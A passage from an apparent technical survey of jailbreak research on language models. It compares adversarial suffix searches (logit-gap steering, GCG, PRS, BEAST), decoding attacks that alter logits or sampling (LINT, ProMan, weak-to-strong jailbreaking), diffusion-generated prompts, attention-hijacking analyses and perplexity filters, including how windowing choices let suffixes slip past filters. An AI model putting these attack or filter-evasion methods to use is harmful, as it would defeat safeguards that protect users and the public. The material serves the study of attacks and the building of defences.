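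Eight attempts usually succeed more often than one, so the researchers also gave the other methods eight attempts. Eight random suffixes with an opening succeeded on 54% of requests, and eight GCG suffixes with an opening succeeded on 65%. In each of the three sets, a single suffix worked on about 31% of requests on average, so the differences between the sets came from combining the suffixes.

Suffixes combine well when they fail on different requests. If eight suffixes each worked on 31% of requests and succeeded independently, at least one would work on 95% of them (1 − 0.69⁸), but if they all worked on the same requests, the combined rate would stay at 31%. The average correlation between the results of two suffixes was 0.22 for logit-gap steering, 0.40 for GCG and 0.54 for random suffixes. Li and Liu acknowledge that this comparison favours their method because it used two kinds of search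 and several objectives, while the GCG runs differed only in their random starting points.

Logit-gap steering's advantage over GCG was largest on some of the most resistant models. On Qwen2.5-72B, its eight suffixes succeeded on 38% of requests, compared with 5% for GCG and 2% for random suffixes. The opening alone can't explain that result. GCG did better on gemma-2b and gemma-7b, partly because of the choice of opening. When Li and Liu repeated their attack with the two-word opening, its success rate rose from 73% to 80% on gemma-2b and from 59% to 72% on gemma-7b.

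The absolute rates depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was stricter on a sample of 300 responses. Based on its verdicts, Li and Liu estimate that the average for eight suffixes would fall from 77% to 58% for logit-gap steering, from 65% to 50% for GCG and from 54% to 44% for random suffixes. The order of the three methods would stay the same.

Finding all eight suffixes took about two minutes on one graphics processor, while a single search with the original form of GCG took more than five hours. The shorter GCG runs that Li and Liu used for the eight-suffix test required about 17 times as much computation as the faster method.

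### Limited access and unfamiliar models

Logit-gap steering needs more of the model's output than PRS does. When only the 20 most likely tokens were visible, they included an affirmative token for at most 8% of requests, so the attack usually couldn't measure the gap. Under this limit, it chose the same first token as it did with all the logits for at most 18% of requests. PRS avoids this problem by using a template that makes the target token likely before the search begins.

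An attacker can instead reuse suffixes from an open model, but the results vary widely between targets. On Mistral-7B, a set of six suffixes from the other model families succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 52% for the two-word opening alone. On GPT-OSS-20B, the best suffix from Qwen reached 50% and the opening alone reached 42%, while the suffixes from Llama and Gemma did much worse than the opening alone. On Claude Haiku 4.5, suffixes reached 5.4% and the opening alone 4.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

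Developers can use the same search to test a fix. Li and Liu trained two Qwen models to refuse requests with four of the phrase-based suffixes, then tried four token-based suffixes left out of training. These still worked on 64% of requests to the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and a new search found others that worked on 56%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the held-out suffixes worked on 1.5% of requests, and a new search found none that worked. The larger model's refusals generalised beyond the four training suffixes, at least with the one training method they tried.

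### The same tools without a jailbreak

Researchers also use prompt search to study what models have learned. In feature visualisation, they choose a direction in a model's internal activity and search for the text that activates it most strongly. If the best prompts all concern magnets, the direction probably represents magnets. These searches don't have to overcome refusals or avoid filters, so they provide separate evidence of how the search methods behave.

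*ADAPT* compared four methods on 486 such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. GCG found a stronger prompt than BEAST on 56% of the features. GCG did better in the model's early layers and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. The two methods often failed on different features.

BEAST is at a disadvantage here because it can only add tokens at the end, which is also where the researchers measure the activation. If a feature responds to one word, BEAST may keep repeating that word even when improving the text before it would work better. GCG can change any position, but it often gets stuck. Runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the strongest activation in real text.

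The new method, ADAPT, uses both gradients and output probabilities. It starts with several separate beam searches, which can insert tokens in the middle of the prompt as well as at the end. It then improves the results by replacing tokens, with some replacements guided by gradients and others sampled from the model's predictions. It found stronger prompts than GCG on 70% of the features and stronger prompts than BEAST on 84%.

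Penalising unlikely text did not help GCG in this task. Heavier penalties led to weaker activations. Three people, one of them from the research team, rated how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed what each feature represented. They found GCG's prompts no clearer with a moderate penalty than without one, and ADAPT's prompts clearer than either set.

Text can also make its subject clear without being a natural sentence. When the researchers searched for a prompt to activate two features at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets, the result included "Stark magnet". Stark is the surname of a Marvel hero.

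## Changing the response's logits and leaving the prompt alone

The attacks described so far all change the text that the model reads. In a decoding attack, someone running the model themselves sends the request in plain words and changes how the software turns logits into a response.

In the limerick example, the logits for the first token of the response were 9 for "Sorry" and 6 for "Sure". Ignoring all other tokens, "Sure" has a probability of 4.7%. An attacker can pick "Sure" regardless of its probability, flatten the probabilities so that sampling selects it more often, or add numbers to the logits so that "Sure" has the highest logit. Researchers have published attacks of all three kinds, and Yi and colleagues class them all as logits-based.

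These attacks leave the prompt as ordinary text, so any loss of readability can only appear in the response. Yi and colleagues warn about disfluent output but cite no measurements, though the papers on the attacks do report some, and the results differ between the three kinds of attack.

### Forcing a few tokens

*Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced LINT, which lets the model respond to a question and looks for the sentence where it starts to refuse. LINT discards the response from there on and tries other first tokens for that sentence, including some that the model ranks low. The model completes a sentence from each token, and a second language model picks the sentence that best fits an answer to the question. If the model refuses again later, LINT repeats the process there.

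LINT needed to force only a few tokens in tests by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, who shared the survey's worry that forcing too many would spoil the answer. The five general-purpose open models they tested needed 2.4 to 3.0 forced tokens on average to give a complete answer of more than 200 tokens. After each one, the models continued for 74 to 90 tokens on average before LINT forced another.

Replacing a few tokens hardly affects a response's overall perplexity. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, which gives a perplexity of 2. Replacing three of them with tokens that have a probability of 0.001 would raise the perplexity only to 2.2. Replacing 100 of them would raise it to about 45.

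A token can also be improbable and still be good English. The limerick model gives "Sure" a low probability because its developers trained it to refuse, although "Sure" is a natural way to begin an answer. "Turbine" would be improbable because it doesn't fit. LINT compares whole sentences, so it can choose tokens like "Sure" and avoid ones like "turbine".

The researchers read the responses to 50 harmful questions, compared them with sample answers, and judged 92% of first attempts relevant, complete and clear. This is direct evidence about quality, but the researchers were rating their own method without outside raters. On Llama-2-70B, LINT succeeded on 47 of the 50 questions at the first attempt and GCG on 31, even though GCG's responses did not have to be clear to count.

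The choice of sentence and position greatly affected LINT's success. When LINT forced only the first token of the response, it succeeded on 26 questions instead of 47. When it only avoided sentences with negative words, it succeeded on 14.

LINT did much worse on a version of Code Llama built to complete Python code, with one success in 50, because the model kept repeating itself. Penalising repetition raised the number of successes to 30. Zhang, Shen and colleagues attribute the repetition to a known weakness of language models, so the forced tokens may not have caused it.

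*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProMan, which forces the model to begin its response with agreement and replaces negative words in the rest of the response with their opposites. The replacements can leave a sentence fluent but false, as in the paper's illustration, where ProMan changes "illegal" to "legal".

On 520 harmful requests to a model based on Llama-2, 90% of the responses were affirmative and free of common refusal words, but a separate language model judged only 69% of all the responses harmful. So at least 21% sounded compliant but didn't give the attacker what they wanted. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 92% and 91%.

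### Changing how the model samples

Most chatbots pick each token at random according to its probability. The person running the model can raise the temperature to make the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 2, the difference between the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure" shrinks from 3 to 1.5, and the probability of "Sure" rises from 4.7% to 18%. Other settings limit the choice to the most likely tokens.

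In 2023, Huang and colleagues published an attack that tries many such settings on the same request and keeps the response that best serves the attacker. Yi and colleagues report that it achieved a significant success rate across 11 models.

Unlike LINT, which intervenes at only a few tokens, a high temperature acts on every token. It makes "Sure" more likely at the start of the response, but it also makes an out-of-place word such as "turbine" more likely in the middle of a sentence. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that newer sampling methods reduce this problem by dropping the least likely tokens at each position, with a cut-off that depends on how uncertain the model is there.

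Howard and colleagues tested seven open models with such methods, including Qwen3.8-27B and three sizes of Gemma 4. They first recorded which requests each model refused under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. At a high temperature, the models still gave a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time. But when the researchers drew ten responses to each refused request, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Not all of these requests were harmful, because about half of the full test set consisted of requests that a model should answer.

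Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used only harmful requests and a lower range of temperatures. He sent 876 requests to four open models, trying each request with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18–28% of the requests, the outcome changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, at 3.0% of responses, which Larsen suggests may be because the text was less coherent. Some outcomes changed even under greedy decoding, because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and inconsistent verdicts from the judge.

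These results suggest that much of the success of Huang and colleagues' attack comes from repeated attempts. A high temperature may produce mostly refusals and some nonsense, but the attacker needs only one useful answer. The effect of temperature also varies between models. In *SafeChain* (2025), a safety score for the reasoning model R1-7B fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose, while limiting the candidate tokens made little difference.

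### Borrowing the difference between two small models

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, change a large model's logits with the help of two small ones. One small model refuses harmful requests, and the other is a copy that the attacker has retrained to comply. For every possible next token, the attack computes

new logit = large model's logit + (retrained small model's logit − original small model's logit)

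Suppose the original small model gives "Sorry" a logit of 8 and "Sure" 6, and the copy retrained to write limericks gives them 3 and 7. The differences are −5 and +1. Adding them to the large model's logits of 9 and 6 gives 4 and 7, so "Sure" now has a probability of about 95%. The attacker can strengthen the effect by multiplying the differences by a number greater than 1. The models have to share a vocabulary so that the logits refer to the same tokens.

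Zhao and colleagues compared the predictions of safe and retrained models over 500 responses. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and grew more alike as the response went on. Later in the response, the two small models' predictions therefore largely cancel out, and the large model writes most of the text as it normally would. This also helps explain why LINT needs to force so few tokens.

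They then compared several attacks on Llama-2-70B, including their own rerun of the attack by Huang and colleagues. The first column of figures gives the share of responses to 520 harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase. The second gives GPT-4's average rating of harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, for a random 30% of the data:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
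| None | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| Best of many temperatures | 80.3% | 1.75 |
| Best of many limits on the number of candidate tokens | 61.9% | 1.13 |
| GCG | 56.2% | 3.15 |
| Two small models, one without safety training | 35.7% | 3.36 |
| Two small models, one retrained to comply | 99.2% | 4.07 |

Changing the temperature removed refusal phrases from more responses than GCG did, but the responses were rated much less harmful. Limiting the candidate tokens removed the refusal phrases from 62% of responses, but left them barely more harmful than the model's ordinary refusals. A low rating could mean that a response was incoherent, off topic or simply harmless. The ratings are also rough, since some averages for other attacks fall below the scale's stated minimum of 1. GCG was at a disadvantage in the comparison because its suffix came from Vicuna models.

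*Who's asking?* (2024) tested another way of changing the output, and its human raters did separate harmful responses from uninformative ones. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally computes its logits from the last one. Computing them from an earlier layer produced more harmful responses, but it also made the text less fluent, which led to more uninformative responses. The trade-off that Yi and colleagues describe did appear in this study.

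The attack with two small models seems to avoid most of it, but its 99% success rate should be compared with a baseline. The retrained 7-billion-parameter model alone answered 96.5% of the requests, with an average harmfulness of 3.47, so the large model mainly improved the answers. The success rate is even less informative for some other models. InternLM-20B, for example, responded to 92% of requests without a refusal phrase before any attack.

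Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack with a system prompt, and it still succeeded on at least 96.5% of requests to two sizes of Llama-2. They note that Huang and colleagues reported no successes with a system prompt.

### Input filters and control of decoding

A perplexity filter has nothing to detect in these prompts. A filter that judges the subject of a request might work better here than on disguised prompts, because the attacker has no reason to hide what they want. But an attacker who runs the model can leave out both filters. Zhang, Guo and colleagues likewise consider defences that screen or rewrite prompts useful only against attackers who can do no more than query the model.

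A company that runs a model on its own servers controls how the model picks tokens, so its exposure to these attacks depends on what its interface allows. In 2023, some of OpenAI's interfaces showed the five most likely tokens at each position. An attacker could pick one, add it to the text and ask the model to continue. LINT succeeded this way on 76% of questions put to two versions of GPT-3.5 and 46% of those put to an older model.

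LINT succeeded on only 8% of questions to Llama-2-70B with the same limit of five tokens. Adding an affirmative opening to the response raised the success rate to 66%. Hiding most of the probabilities is therefore a weak defence if users can also write the start of the model's response.

Companies can let users choose a high temperature and still protect refusals. Howard and colleagues' method first generates the start of a greedy response. If this start matches a known refusal, the method finishes the greedy response and returns it. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples a new response at the chosen temperature. The method raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2–4% to the typical response time for requests the model did not refuse.

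A short check is enough because refusals usually begin the same way. In one test, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals began with the same words. The method doesn't help if the greedy response already complies, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can sample without it. A company can also check the finished response, but this works only while the company controls the output.

### Safeguards for open-weight models

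Developers lose these controls when they publish a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can no longer monitor how people use the model, and that a corrected version helps only if users adopt it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists refusals, monitoring and intervention among the defences that users can disable.

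Recent work therefore tries to build safeguards into the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers have begun to use training methods that make models resist harmful changes and to filter harmful material from training data. OpenAI used some of these techniques for gpt-oss and reported that maliciously retrained versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But according to the same report, retraining can still disable safeguards, and it is uncertain how well they work against real attacks.

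Researchers also lack a common way to test such safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, found that earlier studies differed in their attacks, assumptions and measures of success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment has to consider what a model could do after malicious retraining.

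Making a model resist retraining may not stop an attack on decoding, because such an attack leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zhao and colleagues tried a defence aimed more directly at these attacks, training Llama-2-13B to make harmful answers less likely. This lowered the success rate of the sampling attack by 20–40 percentage points, but lowered the success rate of their own attack by only 5–10.

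Zhang, Shen and colleagues argue that removing harmful knowledge from the model may be safest, since changing which tokens it chooses cannot recover what it never learned. But a model with web access might find the missing information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that no tamper-resistant safeguard yet addresses this problem, and that researchers have not directly tested how much a large model's ignorance of a subject would limit its searches.

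Tse and colleagues expect mostly well-resourced actors to misuse the largest open models, because running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The attack with two small models makes retraining less of a barrier, because the attacker retrains only a small model. Running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter one adds about 20% to the computation for each request.

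## How readable the prompts are

Guo and colleagues scored the prompts from every attack in their comparison with one model, Vicuna-7B, so their figures allow a direct comparison between methods. These are the perplexities of the prompts for four small chatbots:

| Attack | What favours likely text | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Nothing reported | 13,932 | 18,220 | 3,856 | 14,758 |
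| PEZ | Nothing reported | 5,408 | 15,127 | 3,470 | 7,307 |
| GCG | Nothing | 822 | 407 | 814 | 5,740 |
| GCG-reg | Penalty on unlikely text | 78 | 51 | 123 | 1,142 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | Readability term at both stages of the search | 33 | 50 | 80 | 152 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | Handwritten starting prompts | 15 | 15 | not reported | 102 |
| COLD-Attack | Fluency energy and guided decoding | 33 | 31 | 26 | 25 |

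All of these attacks except AutoDAN-Liu use gradients, yet the perplexities for Llama-2 range from 25 to 14,758. GBDA and PEZ had the highest perplexities but rarely worked, so garbled text doesn't make an attack strong.

### What happens when an attack favours likely text

GCG and GCG-reg give the cleanest comparison because they used the same settings apart from GCG-reg's penalty on unlikely text. The penalty cut perplexity by a factor of 5 (on Llama-2) to 11 (on Vicuna). It also lowered the success rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 40 percentage points.

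Llama-2 was the hardest of the four models for most attacks, and GCG, GCG-reg and both AutoDANs produced their least natural prompts for it, but COLD-Attack did not. An attack that weighs readability against success can sacrifice readability when the target resists, whereas COLD-Attack's last step always picks from a language model's list of likely tokens. Resistance seems to lower COLD-Attack's success rate instead, since that rate was lowest on Llama-2. Perplexity also depended on where the new text went. It was 29–39 for paraphrases and 45–99 for insertions, probably because an insertion has to lead into a fixed instruction.

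The evidence on logit tables is less direct. GBDA and COLD-Attack both use gradients to adjust a table of logits, and COLD-Attack's perplexity on Llama-2 is about 590 times lower than GBDA's. But COLD-Attack adds both a fluency energy and guided decoding, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Optimising a table of logits can also produce less garbled text than GBDA's jailbreaks. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities of 124 to 747 under GPT-2 when GBDA edited existing sentences to fool a classifier. In that task, GBDA started from natural text and had a fluency term in its objective.

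Searches without gradients show the same pattern. Li and Liu list five suffixes from their own method, logit-gap steering, with perplexities from 18 to 42 and a median of 23. The three GCG suffixes they list have a median of 29,885. Li and Liu also mention three logit-gap variants built without the constraint that keeps phrases fluent, and give representative perplexities of 720 and 3,086. The method uses no gradients with or without this constraint.

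Boreiko and colleagues built a filter that rejects prompts with rare combinations of tokens and tested it on PRS and BEAST, neither of which uses gradients. The filter stopped nearly all the prompts from PRS, which draws on the whole vocabulary, but had little effect on those from BEAST, which samples tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It also stopped GCG, which uses gradients but also draws on the whole vocabulary.

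The pattern extends to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override a developer's instructions to a model. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from handwritten attacks and replaced one token at a time with suggestions from BERT, which takes surrounding words into account. The search used no gradients and raised average perplexity under GPT-2 only from 81 to 128. Prompts by human experts scored 99, and those from a version of GCG 17,464.

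### Why scores from different models don't match

The perplexity of GCG's suffixes is 822 or 5,740 in one of these studies, 17,464 in another and 29,885 in a third. The studies scored different suffixes with different models. Perplexity depends on the scoring model because models learn different probabilities from different training data and split text into different tokens.

Two models can give a sentence the same total probability but different perplexities, because perplexity depends on how many tokens the sentence is split into. Suppose the total probability is e⁻²⁰. With 5 tokens, the average negative log-probability per token is 4 and the perplexity is 55, while with 10 tokens the average is 2 and the perplexity is 7.4.

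Yi and colleagues note that papers on attacks usually compute perplexity with the target model, while papers on defences tend to use one strong model for all prompts. An attack paper's perplexity figures may therefore not be comparable even across its own target models. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using Vicuna-7B throughout. Li and Liu averaged over three Qwen models and warn that this may slightly inflate the scores of suffixes made for Llama and Gemma.

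A fixed perplexity threshold for natural text makes sense only with the model it was chosen for. *One Leak Away* (2025) treats prompts with a perplexity below 150 as linguistically natural. Under GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has a perplexity of 237, so this threshold would accept the first sentence and reject the second.

One remedy is to score the same prompts with several models. *GASP* (2024) did this for its own suffixes and found that their perplexity stayed low under every model. Boreiko and colleagues instead replaced the neural model with counts of neighbouring tokens, which give the same score whatever model is under attack.

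### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Papers on jailbreaks use words such as "readable", "natural" and "interpretable" for three properties that don't always occur together. A prompt is likely if a language model assigns it a high probability, and understandable if a person can tell what it means. Its effect is explicable if someone can say why it makes the model comply.

Many of AutoDAN-Zhu's suffixes have all three properties, because they are fluent English and use familiar tricks such as a fictional setting. Thompson and Sklar found nonsense to which Llama-2 assigned a high probability. Logit-gap steering's stock offers to help are likely and understandable, but a reader might not guess that they would weaken a refusal. GCG's suffixes are neither likely nor understandable, yet researchers can explain part of how they work.

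Perplexity measures only likelihood. It is a reasonable guide to the other two properties when the differences in perplexity are very large, as between 25 and 14,758, but a poor one when they are small.

### Where perplexity misleads

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* uses the two film reviews above to warn against using perplexity to judge whether readers would notice a change. Its third example, "This film is goodd", has a perplexity of 1,045. The typo would hardly slow a reader down but raises the perplexity almost eightfold, while changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and less than doubles it.

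Repetition lowers perplexity, as Thompson and Sklar found. If a suffix consists of the word "rain" twenty times, a model might give the first "rain" a probability of 0.001, the second 0.1 and each of the rest 0.9. The perplexity would be about 1.7, far below that of ordinary prose.

Random characters also have a lower perplexity than one might expect. In Li and Liu's comparison, a random string scored 871, while the most natural of the three GCG suffixes scored 18,204. A model that recognises a run of random lower-case letters has only 26 options for the next one, so its perplexity could fall to about 26 if each letter is a token. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 is much harder to predict. The GCG suffix for Qwen scored 689,161, which is higher than the perplexity of a model that gives each of 150,000 tokens the same probability. A person can't read either kind of string,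 so the difference in perplexity doesn't show which is easier to understand.

Code and formatting can also lower perplexity. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) introduces ATLA, a gradient-guided attack with no fluency term. Its suffixes consist largely of formatting-related tokens, which are common in language models' training data. They had lower perplexity than GCG's on Llama-2 and Vicuna, but the paper calls them nonsensical.

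The choice of language matters too. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests and checked how many their filter, based on a mostly English collection of text, would reject as unnatural:

| Language | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Czech | 51.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
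| Russian | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 0.3% |
| Korean and Chinese | 0% |

These are ordinary sentences that speakers of each language could read easily. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the filter does worse on languages with many word forms, such as Finnish. That doesn't explain why it accepted nearly all the Russian requests, since Russian also has many word forms. The tokenizer, which was designed mainly for English, may be part of the reason. It may split other scripts into very small pieces, which tend to appear next to each other often.

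Finally, averaging over a long prompt can hide a short garbled passage. Suppose 180 tokens of ordinary text have an average negative log-probability of 3, and 20 tokens of suffix have an average of 10. The suffix alone has a perplexity of about 22,000. The average over all 200 tokens is 3.7, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 40. Two studies can report very different perplexities for the same attack if one scores the suffix and the other scores the whole prompt.

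### Ratings by people

Studies of jailbreaks seldom test readability directly by asking people whether they understand the prompts. *One Leak Away* explicitly uses perplexity in place of human judgments. Li, Zhang and colleagues go further and write that their prompts meet "human acceptability thresholds", citing only the perplexity of 128.

Other studies have a language model rate readability instead. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate each request and its suffix together on a scale from 1, "extremely challenging to understand", to 100. Unlike perplexity, such a rating can take meaning into account. But GPT-4 may understand text that would confuse a person, so its ratings need checking against human ones.

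Human ratings are easier to find in neighbouring fields. *EMPRA* (2024) studies attacks that alter documents to raise their search ranking. Two annotators rated how fluent the altered documents were and how hard the changes were to notice, and the paper reports these ratings alongside automatic measures. The HotFlip experiment was a more practical test, because people had to sort the altered news stories by topic. A similar test for jailbreaks could ask people what each prompt is meant to make the model do.

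A penalty on unlikely text doesn't necessarily help people see why a prompt works, as the ratings of GCG's prompts in *ADAPT* showed.

### Token pairs in garbled prompts

A prompt that people can't read may still contain patterns. Boreiko and colleagues looked for them by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams, in a trillion tokens of text from sources such as web pages, books, Reddit and computer code. The estimated probability that token b follows token a is

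p(b | a) = number of times "a b" appears / number of times a appears

The count of every pair is increased by 1, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. When the perplexity computed from these probabilities is high, one can look up exactly which pairs made it high. For natural text, this perplexity correlates well with perplexity under Llama-2-7B.

The method checks only one pair at a time, so it misses phrases like "Los Angeles Times New Roman", which merges the names of a newspaper and a typeface but contains only common pairs. Counting longer sequences would catch this but worked less well as a filter, because many of the longer sequences in ordinary text never appeared in the collection.

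PRS used more common pairs on Llama-3.1-8B than on Llama-2-7B. Boreiko and colleagues suspect this is because Meta trained the newer model on adversarial prompts, which would have made gibberish less effective, but they have no direct evidence of that training. PRS succeeded on 97% of requests to the newer model with its more natural pairs.

They then traced the pairs back to their sources, using prompts from versions of GCG and PRS that they had adapted to avoid rare pairs. Both attacks relied on pairs from code for most of the six models. The results for GCG on Llama-2-7B are harder to interpret because the paper gives conflicting accounts of them. According to the main text, the attack used far more pairs from Reddit, and far fewer from code, than expected from their shares of the collection, but the appendix describes its mix of sources as a close match to the collection.

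These patterns show where the attacks find their material, but they don't explain why a particular combination of tokens overcomes a refusal.

### How GCG suffixes capture attention

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) looked for an explanation inside the model. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma2-2B, optimising each suffix for a single request, and tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

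Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark the start of the model's turn. These marker tokens are central to the attack. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and researchers can block it between chosen parts of the text. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the marker tokens, nearly all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the opening words of the response stopped them only occasionally.

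They also tried the reverse. For pairs of prompts with the same request, they copied the attention output at the marker tokens from the prompt that had worked into the one that had failed. In most cases the failed prompt then worked.

The suffixes do more than get the model to say "Sure", even though the attack loss measures only that kind of opening. Adding a GCG suffix raised the success rate further even when the model's reply already began with an agreeable opening written for it. With most suffixes, blocking attention to the marker tokens still stopped more than 60% of these jailbreaks.

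To measure the suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the attention output at a position is a sum of vectors, one from each token up to that point. They define

dominance of a part of the prompt = (part's contribution · total) / (total · total)

where the dot stands for the dot product. Suppose the total is (4, 0), of which the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1). The suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has 0.25. The values for all parts add up to 1.

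At the last marker token, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of added text, including random characters and words, unrelated facts, formatting instructions, and handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request had very little influence there. Random text is also garbled, so garbling alone doesn't produce this effect.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation was moderate (0.55 in one of the model's later layers), but two further experiments suggest that the link is causal. In one, the researchers changed GCG's objective to reward attention from the marker tokens to the suffix. The average suffix's success rate across requests rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

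In the other experiment, weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the marker tokens reduced the success rate of a set of prompts from about 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

Researchers can thus partly explain the effect of a GCG suffix, although its text means nothing to a reader. The explanation may also apply to some readable prompts. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started GCG from handwritten jailbreaks instead of the usual filler, dominance was higher at the start of the search, and the resulting suffixes usually worked on more requests.

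Other garbled prompts, such as AutoPrompt's triggers and PEZ's image prompts, also carry information that models can use. They mix recognisable words with fragments, and the recognisable words may account for some of their effect.

### Prompts from a diffusion language model

GCG's loss doesn't measure how likely the prompt is. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) takes both this likelihood and the response into account when generating prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. The attacker fixes the response they want, and the model fills in a prompt that might have led to it.

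By Bayes' rule, the probability of each prompt is then

p(prompt | response) = p(prompt) × p(response | prompt) / p(response)

The response is fixed, so the denominator is the same for every prompt. Suppose one prompt has a probability of 10⁻¹² and leads to the response half the time, while a garbled one has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and leads to it 90% of the time. An ideal sampler would produce the first about 56 million times as often as the second. It needs no separate readability term, because the model's distribution over prompts already favours natural text.

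The resulting prompts had about the same perplexity under the target model as harmless chat requests, prompts written by people, and the original harmful requests. The diffusion model that writes the attack prompts uses no gradients and doesn't need access to the target.

The method generated 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any of its prompts drew a harmful response. The success rate was 100% on three ordinary open models, including Llama-3-8B, and 88–100% on three versions of Llama-3-8B with extra training against attacks. GCG reached 70–97% on the ordinary models but only 1–20% on those with extra training.

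The large number of attempts partly explains this. An attack that randomly changes characters in the request also reached 100% on the ordinary models, but it ranged from 2% to 77% on the hardened ones. With 100 prompts per request, the diffusion model's prompts succeeded on 53% of requests to ChatGPT-5, compared with 13% for random changes and 4% for GCG prompts optimised on a Llama model.

Diffusion models trained to follow instructions were poor at writing prompts for a given response, so the attack used one without that training. Among models without it, those trained on more text had higher success rates against the hardened targets. Fixing the start of the prompt lowered the success rate, sometimes because the diffusion model wrote a refusal straight after the fixed words.

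The researchers take the low perplexity as a sign that the prompts are meaningful. This is more plausible for prompts the model produces this way than for prompts found by a search that lowers perplexity directly, which can exploit repetition or the scoring model's mistakes. But low perplexity can't establish that a person would understand the prompts or recognise their purpose.

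## Perplexity filters and attacks adapted to them

Most GCG suffixes are such unlikely text that a language model can detect them without any training on jailbreaks. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. In the first tests, in 2023, such filters caught almost every GCG prompt. Later results were much worse, because many attacks produce readable prompts and because researchers re-optimised the garbled ones to stay under the threshold.

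### Whole prompts and windows

The simplest filter computes a single perplexity for the whole prompt. The logarithm of this number is a weighted average over the parts of the prompt:

log perplexity of prompt = (n₁ × log perplexity of request + n₂ × log perplexity of suffix) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens in the request and the suffix, and the model scores the suffix as a continuation of the request. The suffix has less effect on the prompt's perplexity when the ordinary text is longer. In the earlier example, the 20-token suffix has an average negative log-probability of 10. If the ordinary text averages 3, a prompt with 15 tokens of it has a perplexity of about 1,100, so a threshold of 1,000 catches it. With 16 tokens, the perplexity falls to about 980 and the prompt passes.

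A windowed filter instead scores short stretches of the prompt and uses the highest score. A window entirely inside this suffix has a perplexity of about 22,000, however much ordinary text comes before it.

The position of the windows also matters, because some filters cut the prompt into consecutive chunks, which can split the suffix. If two 20-token chunks each contain half of the suffix and ten ordinary tokens, both have an average of 6.5 and a perplexity of 665, so both pass a threshold of 1,000. A window that slides along one token at a time eventually covers the whole suffix and nothing else. Shorter chunks also help, since at least one ten-token chunk always falls entirely inside a 20-token suffix.

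A perplexity filter that checks short windows of a prompt causes more false alarms than one that averages over the whole prompt. An average over ten tokens can jump because of one unusual surname, and a long prompt has many windows that could each set off the filter. If every window had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, a prompt with 200 windows would have about a 2% chance. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher threshold.

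The defender must also choose a scoring model, either the protected model or a separate one. *LatentBreak* (2025) tests both options and reports that some models are worse than others at detecting a garbled stretch. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further than window-based filtering and aims to identify the individual tokens that belong to an attack.

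### The first tests

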